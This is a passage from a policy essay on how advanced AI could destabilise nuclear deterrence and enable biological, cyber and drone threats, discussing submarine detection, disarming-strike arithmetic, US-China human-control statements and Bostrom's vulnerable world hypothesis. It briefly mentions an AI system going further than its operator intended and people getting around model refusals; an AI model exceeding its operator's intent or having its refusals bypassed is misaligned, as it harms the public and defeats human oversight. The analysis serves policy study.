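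One human invention is a narrow basis for comparison, and such results go out of date quickly. The Next Web also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. METR, the non-profit that runs these measurements, is running out of sufficiently long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one Claude model could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A government that relies on such tests could therefore learn of an acceleration late.

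### How long armed forces take to adjust

The weapons that matter most for retaliation change slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. It intends to keep the class in service until late in the century, so the designers had to guess which ways of finding a submarine would exist by then.

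Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for the development of weapons and one for the progress of science, and they expect AI to put them out of sync. One of their examples is protein structure prediction. At the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, programs would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An analyst in 2015 would have had little reason to expect that accuracy within a few years. This is good evidence that forecasts based on past trends can fail badly. It is weaker evidence of how fast a military balance can shift, because much more work is needed to get from a protein's shape to a weapon or a drug.

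Adjustment times also depend on how urgent governments think the problem is. The US Navy took only about four years from the start of the Polaris programme to the first patrol. Some responses are much quicker, such as sending submarines to sea, moving missile trucks or disconnecting a command network. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping a wide variety of retaliatory weapons ready, including types that the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could invite a destabilising arms race. In Richardson's terms, keeping such a variety could raise *k* and so slow the settling it was meant to speed up.

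Agreements and decisions take time as well. The superpowers needed nearly 27 years after Hiroshima to limit their long-range missiles. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, with people thinking and acting no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

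### Huntington's case for races in quality

Some strategists have thought that a stream of new weapons could help to keep the peace. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, distinguished races in quantity, in which rivals build more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which they replace old types with better ones. In a race in quantity, one side eventually gets a lead that the other cannot close, and the burden on taxpayers and conscripts grows until war may seem preferable to continuing the race. Huntington compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes. The loser of one round has a new chance in the next, so the rivals stay roughly equal and neither is desperate. A race in quality also costs less if new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as iron-armoured warships replaced wooden ones.

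Ironclads are Huntington's best example of how briefly a lead lasts. France launched its first in November 1859, and Britain followed 13 months later. France had at least as many ironclads as Britain until 1865, but by 1866 Britain led 19 to 13. Huntington also pointed out that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. The ten-month figure understates the gap, because the Soviet device of 1953 was a more limited design and the Soviets did not test a true equivalent until November 1955.

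He gave two reasons why leads are short. Scientists who work separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. And a new weapon takes years to get from design to large numbers, so the rival hears of it and starts its own programme before the leader has enough to win a war. AI could remove that delay, because a state can copy a new cyber weapon onto thousands of machines as soon as it works. A state with a lead of a few months might then be able to do a great deal of damage. But software is easy to steal. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers, which would tend to keep rivals close together.

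The historical support for Huntington's theory is thin. In a 1987 reprint, the editors classified the outcomes of the twelve finished races on his list. By their count and his dates, five ended in war after about 5 years on average, three ended in arms control after about 11, and four petered out after about 20. These averages seem to fit his claim that war is most likely early in a race, but four of the five wars were parts of the Second World War, and war itself cuts a race short.

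Huntington's argument also has an internal tension. He thought the opening of a race was dangerous because the old balance had gone and a regular pattern of move and countermove had not yet formed. He called a race "abortive" if that pattern never formed. Yet he also wrote that under rapid innovation, races are "always beginning, never ending". If every new weapon brings back the dangers of the opening phase, faster innovation should make war more likely. He could have answered that two governments used to competing remain familiar with each other when one of them launches a new type of ship. That answer is convincing for a weapon that does an old job better, but much less so for one that threatens the other side's second-strike capability.

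### Whether a quick transition is safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a different argument for speed. Her chapter in the same collection is about the period before AGI, when states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than the technology itself, because governments assume the worst when they cannot see their rivals' progress. A quick and visible transition would leave them less time to miscalculate and let them settle their expectations. AGI might then help by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

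Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments and competing companies can observe test results and the scale of training. Her argument depends heavily on the second assumption, since a fast, secret race would leave states with less time and no better information. Kreps recognises that code is easy to hide and that a state may be worse off if it opens up alone. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, and thinks openness could grow in small steps.

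Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous. Companies in a tight race cut corners on safety and security, and he gives evidence that they already do. Developers used to sometimes hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to test it. Three leading companies had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also argues that the Cold War balance became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking and contact between the two militaries, whereas AI could transform the situation in weeks or months. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so he and Kreps were picturing very different transitions.

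Some invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose that a slow transition lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of war each year, or 33 per cent overall. A 4-year transition would be safer if the annual risk were 5 per cent (19 per cent overall), but more dangerous if it were 12 per cent (40 per cent overall). The faster transition is safer only if it raises the annual risk less than about fivefold. Nobody knows the actual multiple, but Brundage's examples are a reason to think that it is well above one. The comparison also favours Kreps by assuming that the danger ends when AGI arrives. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, new weapons will start to appear faster at that point.

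### Observations that would tell these views apart

For each class of weapon, analysts could record the time between major new capabilities and the time needed to field a response to each. If new capabilities repeatedly arrive before the responses to earlier ones, the rivalry is not stabilising. Long intervals between capabilities would support those who expect gradual change, such as the political scientist Michael Mazarr. Proposals to limit the pace of AI development are meant to lengthen these intervals, while better defences and faster procurement shorten response times.

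The prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade would gain support if AI systems began to match human inventions in repeated tests like Epoch AI's, and especially if the time from idea to working prototype fell in fields that need physical experiments. It would lose support if AI took over more tasks while discoveries came no faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that the most extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

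Huntington's view holds as long as the rival catches up before the leader can deploy the new weapon in decisive numbers. Testing it therefore means comparing the length of each lead with the time the leader needs for that deployment. Huntington also warned that a state that stops innovating and puts its resources into making more of its existing weapons is probably preparing for war.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about effects that can be observed during the race. If Kreps is right, rapid progress under open conditions should make American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI more accurate and reduce false alarms. If Brundage is right, companies can be expected to shorten safety testing and disclose less whenever a competitor catches up.

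## Keeping nuclear retaliation certain

Nuclear forces are slow to change, and weaker countries depend on them to deter stronger ones. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Without a second-strike capability, it would probably lose a war against a stronger country, as would Russia or China against a rival with much better AI.

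Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast how an attacker might prevent nuclear retaliation. The attacker could destroy every nuclear weapon before its owner fires it, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. A real attack would probably combine all three.

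### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far in it, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI would have to pick out very faint traces of them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. To prevent retaliation, it would have to find every submarine on patrol at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

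Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could find and follow another country's submarines. Radar satellites would look for the wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Other satellites would fire laser pulses, which in clear weather can reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

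The drones are the weak part of this plan, since most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. Submarine owners also have cheap ways to confuse a search, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines in guarded waters near home, and Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that they could even use Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

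AI is more likely to help an attacker find missile trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a program has plenty of pictures from which to learn to recognise them. An attacker that knows roughly where a truck is can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and AI would help by shrinking that area.

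The attack also has to arrive quickly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a truck can move while the attacker relays its position and the missiles are in flight. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck that could drive in any direction might be anywhere within 20 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the area is a quarter of that. Pimpale notes that submarine missiles on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes.

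The defender can respond with simple means, such as nets over roads, faster trucks and decoys. Suppose it has 100 real launchers and 400 decoys that look the same from above, and the attacker can strike only 200 vehicles. Even if every strike succeeds, about 60 real launchers will survive.

### Cutting the link to the weapons

A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. The American system for warning, decision and communication has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten this system, and also the hardest to assess. To succeed, an attacker would have to get into several separate networks, remain unnoticed, and disable them all at the right moment with software it had never tried on the real target. A defender that found the intruder first might conclude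 that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

Fearon recommends separating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and sending orders in random codes printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that the weapons themselves are old technology and are not networked, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and AI does not help an attacker there because the bunkers are hard to break open, not hard to find.

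Disrupting communications also only delays retaliation, since the defender will try to restore them. The attacker therefore has to destroy the weapons before that happens, and crews may be able to launch some of them without a new order. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it ever fully entered service.

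### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is the last barrier, and so far a weak one. A system protecting the United States would have less than 30 minutes to detect missiles from Russia or China, predict their paths and hit them as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy estimates that a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would not stop Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and distinguish warheads from decoys. However, it would have to learn the difference largely from an adversary's missile tests, which the adversary could stage to mislead it.

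Pimpale's more ambitious argument is based on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, defence is a bad investment. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence becomes the better investment, and the leading country could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

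That example requires the price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys. Even a factor of ten may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending and research and administration make up the rest, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI did all the research and administration for free. Pimpale replies that components would get cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a good argument for equipment made in small numbers, but a country that ordered tens of thousands of interceptors would already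 be spreading the design costs over many units.

A nearly perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles without a crew. Fearon also points out that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

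Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is the individual chance raised to the power of 100. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 80 per cent of the surviving warheads.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead gets through the defence |
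|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher will still probably face retaliation. The last column illustrates why even a modest missile defence can worry a rival.

The launchers' chances of survival are no longer independent if a single failure can affect all of them. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and also a 30 per cent chance of blocking the link that carries launch orders until it has destroyed the rest. The chance of no retaliation is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.006, or about 30 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Building another 100 launchers would hardly change this if they relied on the same link for their orders. Adding a second link that was equally likely to fail, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the figure to about 10 per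 cent.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker as well. If it sends two warheads at each launcher and all misses are independent, the chance of destroying each launcher rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 100 rises to 78 per cent. But suppose half of the misses with one warhead happen because the launcher is not where the attacker thought. In those cases the second warhead will land in the same wrong place, so the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 7 per cent.

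The attacker also has to know these probabilities before it acts. To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and it cannot run such trials against another country's hidden launchers.

One surviving launcher may deter some attackers but not others. Many academic strategists hold that even a few nuclear explosions in its cities would deter any sane government. But American policy has long rested on damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, some will almost certainly survive, but there is a 62 per cent chance that no more than five will. An improvement in AI could therefore matter a great deal under damage limitation even if it makes no difference under the academic strategists'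 view.

### Where the disagreement lies

Fearon's main objection to a disarming strike is that it could happen only once, so thousands of untested steps would have to work together the first time. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators can correct their mistakes because it runs every day. More intelligence would not remove the difficulty of succeeding on the first attempt, because it could not reveal where a launcher will go if its commander decides by tossing a coin. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar argument and add that armed forces are slow to test new technology and change their plans. They also doubt that a president would stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

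Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more worried. In *Against racing to AGI*, they describe three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and might also knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI could reveal where those weapons are. Military staffs that rely on AI advice might escalate a crisis faster or by mistake. Yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, because domination might require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its work.

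Part of the dispute is about facts. The sceptics have the better case on submarines, because nobody has shown that satellites and drones can follow every one, and Pimpale's own evidence is that radar can detect wakes in certain conditions. Their case is weaker on missile trucks, where AI would be doing what it already does well with data that governments already have. The factual dispute also covers how much cheaper AI can make satellites and interceptors, and Pimpale's figures do not yet support a reversal of the cost-exchange ratio.

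The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed. Pimpale agrees that a country falling behind could build more silos, submarines and trucks, but argues that the leader could counter each addition for less than it cost. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened countries can adapt, and accepts that very fast progress could create what the podcast calls windows of vulnerability. Fearon likewise thinks time lags could matter for conventional forces. The sceptics expect slow institutions to restrain an attacker, but these would hold back the defender too.

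Some advances would give rivals more warning than others. They could watch a country launch thousands of radar satellites, and if Pimpale's date of the mid-2030s is right, they have nearly as long to respond as the United States needs to build one new missile submarine. But they might not notice if better software began finding missile trucks in images the United States already collects. The most urgent dangers therefore seem to be cyberattacks on command networks and software that makes better use of existing sensors, although large satellite projects get more attention.

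### When a belief is enough

If leaders wrongly conclude that AI has exposed their submarines, they will be as quick to strike first as the country with vulnerable forces in the earlier crisis example. If their rival sees them preparing to fire, it may strike first.

This can start long before anyone has built the weapons. Pimpale expects governments that foresee the danger to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and threaten each other's satellites and chip factories. A government that overestimated its AI could do even more damage by launching a disarming strike that failed and provoked the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

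Horowitz offers a way to judge when such mistakes are most likely. People often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments. Their expectations come to match what it can do only as they gain experience. He thinks the first period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In 2003, for example, operators of American Patriot missiles relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. The second period is also risky, because an operator who distrusts a good warning system may miss its evidence that an alarm is false. Horowitz says not every technology follows this pattern, and there is little evidence so far on AI in nuclear forces.

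He also argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A country that fears losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of an attack has a reason to let machines act in their place. North Korea and Pakistan may be more tempted to do this than the United States. So a government has some interest in its rival being confident that it can retaliate, as McNamara told the senators. Boasting about being able to find the rival's weapons can be harmful even when the boast is false, because it can weaken that confidence.

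### Protective steps and their side effects

The quickest protection is to disperse weapons by sending submarines to sea and missile trucks away from their bases. In a crisis, though, this can look like preparation for an attack, and trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites will have more accidents. Decoys are also fairly quick to build and do not add to the number of real weapons. Their main drawback is that a rival may respond by building enough warheads to hit all the decoys and real weapons.

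Hardening takes longer, but a deeper command bunker threatens nobody. Hardening silos helps less, since an attacker knows where they are and may soon have missiles that land within metres of their targets. Separate communication links are probably a better use of the money, because they guard against a failure that could disable every launcher at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, and bring AI experts into nuclear planning. These steps make sense however fast AI develops.

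Generous and colleagues favour diverse delivery systems. These could be a familiar mix of submarines, aircraft and trucks, but some of the newer ideas are alarming. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines or bombers could stay out for months or longer, which might reassure a country with few weapons, but nobody would be on board to notice a mistake. Fearon thinks a threatened country might hide small bombs inside its rival's territory. These would be very hard to destroy in a first strike, but a war could start if the rival found one, and their guards would be far from the government that owned them.

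Other measures make retaliation more certain by making it easier to start. A president could let officers launch without a new order, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme "dead hand" arrangement, in which missiles would launch automatically unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals to stop them. Such a system might deter an attack on a country's leaders, but it could also start a nuclear war if the transmitter broke.

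The most tempting way to keep retaliation certain is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. It needs no new weapons and seems to remove the need for existing ones to survive an attack, but it makes the decision to fire depend on the warning being correct. Suppose that in any year the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a convincing false alarm is 1 in 100. Ten out of every eleven convincing warnings would then be false. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. AI might recognise a real launch sooner and leave more time to think. However, it would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, and an officer who had come to trust it might not question a false alarm as Petrov did.

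Hidden submarines and reliable communications are therefore safer responses than preparing to launch faster, because they let a government wait before deciding whether to retaliate. If AI made submarines easy to find, governments would find it much harder to choose waiting over a faster launch. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but sees little reason for the leading country to sign. Countries would also struggle to make credible promises to obey such a treaty.

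### What the United States and China have said about human control

Keeping people in charge of launch decisions guards against machine error but does not make submarines harder to detect. It is still the only measure in this area on which the American and Chinese leaders have publicly agreed. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The statement was a single sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no definitions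 and no means of checking compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further, at least in conversation, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after the agreement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

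Voice of America reported in November 2026 that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but this is a general principle rather than a rule for military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a plan to build a relationship of "strategic stability". The phrase seems to describe relations as a whole, including trade and drug control, rather than the nuclear balance in particular. As Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI will work.

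The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement, but it is weaker in other ways. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving the only option a computer offers with two minutes left. Nobody has said which operations count as major. Both formulas also leave room for AI in early warning and in choosing targets, where a mistake could mislead the person who decides. They might not even rule out a dead hand, since a government could argue that a human made the decision by switching it on.

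Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He wants the nuclear powers to commit to this formally, preferably in a binding way, and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also urges them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That last proposal could do the most to make human control meaningful, because it would give the human time to think, but a government will accept it only if it believes its weapons can survive an attack.

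## Containing biological, cyber and drone threats that retaliation does not reach

Submarines that survive an attack deter an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked and can destroy something the attacker values. Satellites and radar nearly always show where a long-range missile came from. An engineered disease, a computer intrusion or a swarm of cheap drones may leave no trace of its origin, and the people behind it may have no country to retaliate against.

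### Why threats of punishment fail

Doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence even against a calculating government. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. Attacking makes no sense if the victim is certain to identify the attacker, but if the chance of identification is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and the attack is worthwhile. The victim could threaten harsher retaliation, but it might then hit the wrong country.

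Small groups are even harder to deter. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Its leader taught that the end of the world was near, and its members lived among millions of uninvolved people. The cult had plenty of money, but it failed with biological weapons mainly because it lacked expertise, and fear of the response played little part.

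Threats of retaliation also cannot deter accidents, such as a laboratory leak or an AI system that goes further than its operator intended. States can still threaten governments that shelter or supply attackers. This may make those governments police their territory better, but they cannot hand over attackers they have not found.

If punishment fails, the remaining options are denial, limits on access and shared bans. Limits on access are a form of nonproliferation, which aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Shared bans restrain those who see that they would be worse off if everyone had the weapon. But with thousands of possible attackers, a few will always want to break a ban, so an arrangement is stable only if it can survive their attempts.

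### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if such attempts became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it dismissed would have guessed the reason, and foreign physicists would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, it could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched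 uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom considers this lucky, because nobody knew bombs would be so hard to make before doing the research.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to coordinate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom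 leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

An attack that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

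He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is both destructive and impossible to deter. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be at least 8,000. The danger depends on how many of them also have the necessary skill and equipment. Suppose people with these means are no more likely to be destructive than anyone else. If one person in 100,000 has the means, the expected number with both motive and means is 0.08. If AI raises that share to one in 100, the expected number is 80.

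Persuading people to be less destructive would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose that all 8,000 would-be attackers have the means, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between 1 and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is then 78 per cent. If a vast education campaign halved their number, the chance would still be 72 per cent. Bostrom reaches a similar result, a reduction in risk of perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The same calculation applies to access limits, but they can sometimes cut the number of capable people a thousandfold, which no persuasion campaign is likely to achieve.

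### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom argues that a general remedy would need both strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. To show what the policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send the police. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

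The main objection is that such a system could harm a free society. It could protect a dictatorship from revolt or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else, and people who knew they were always on record might stop saying anything unusual. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Bostrom raises these dangers himself and does not say whether they outweigh the benefits. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because they might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. But he also quotes a warning that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people controlled it.

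False alarms are a more practical problem. A system that caught 99 per cent of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 8 million innocent people worldwide, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several great cities the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. If the police locked up everyone the system flagged, the ratio would be ten times higher. Human review would reduce arrests, but somebody would have to investigate millions of people.

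The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if the world does not change how it governs itself. He regards the Vulnerable and Friendly World Hypotheses as ends of a range, and points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine where the world lies on it. For instance, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have.

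Nielsen's observation means that preparation can turn a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, into a grey one, which does harm but is survivable. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and lists narrower measures such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety, since the benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for it, and suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI. For threats that are already known, these measures are a much better choice than universal surveillance. The case for surveillance would be stronger if a weapon appeared that almost anyone could afford and no defence could blunt.

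### How long a price barrier lasts

Many capabilities are safe from misuse for now only because few people can afford them. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a dangerous capability costs $1 million today, only a company or a rich group can afford it. If its price falls at the same rate, it will cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three, which a teenager with savings could pay.

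If prices keep falling this fast, a capability that costs $100 million today would reach $455 less than two years after one that costs $1 million today. Measures that only make an attack more expensive would therefore delay the problem by months.

The trend tracks the cost of using AI to answer test questions, so it does not apply to physical materials. Suppose that $200,000 of the $1 million pays for equipment, materials and laboratory time, and that these get no cheaper. After three years, the total would still be a little over $200,000. This limit is clearest for nuclear weapons, which require materials such as plutonium that AI advice cannot supply.

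The trend also doesn't show when a capability will first appear, because it measures how quickly an existing one gets cheaper. If only closed models, which their developers run on their own computers, have the capability, and those models refuse to help, then the refusals keep people out, not the price. That barrier lasts until someone gets around the refusals or an equally capable open-weight model appears. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model privately. Restrictions on chip exports could also slow the fall in price for some buyers.

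The rate varies widely. On one PhD-level science test, the cost per question fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, much faster than 13-fold a year. The three-year figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a barrier can disappear when thinking is the only expensive part.

### Biological weapons

Much of the barrier to making a biological weapon is physical. Someone has to obtain material and do delicate work by hand, which takes skill that does not come from reading instructions. This physical barrier is also weakening. NTI, an American non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, reports that automated laboratories, including "cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. They may allow AI to run whole research projects within a decade. NTI concludes that such laboratories need built-in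 safeguards, since no technician may be present to notice a suspicious order.

The most detailed estimates of how AI changes the risk come from a 2025 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

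The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The median was 1.25 per cent in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if the leading models had closed weights and safeguards that were protected against attempts to bypass them, and major economies required companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers. The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 14 per cent at a constant annual risk of 1.5 per cent, and about 4 per cent at 0.4 per cent.

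These are opinions about an event with few precedents, and people who study biosecurity may be more worried than other biologists. The experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most of them expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. By their own reasoning, their baseline estimate was therefore too low.

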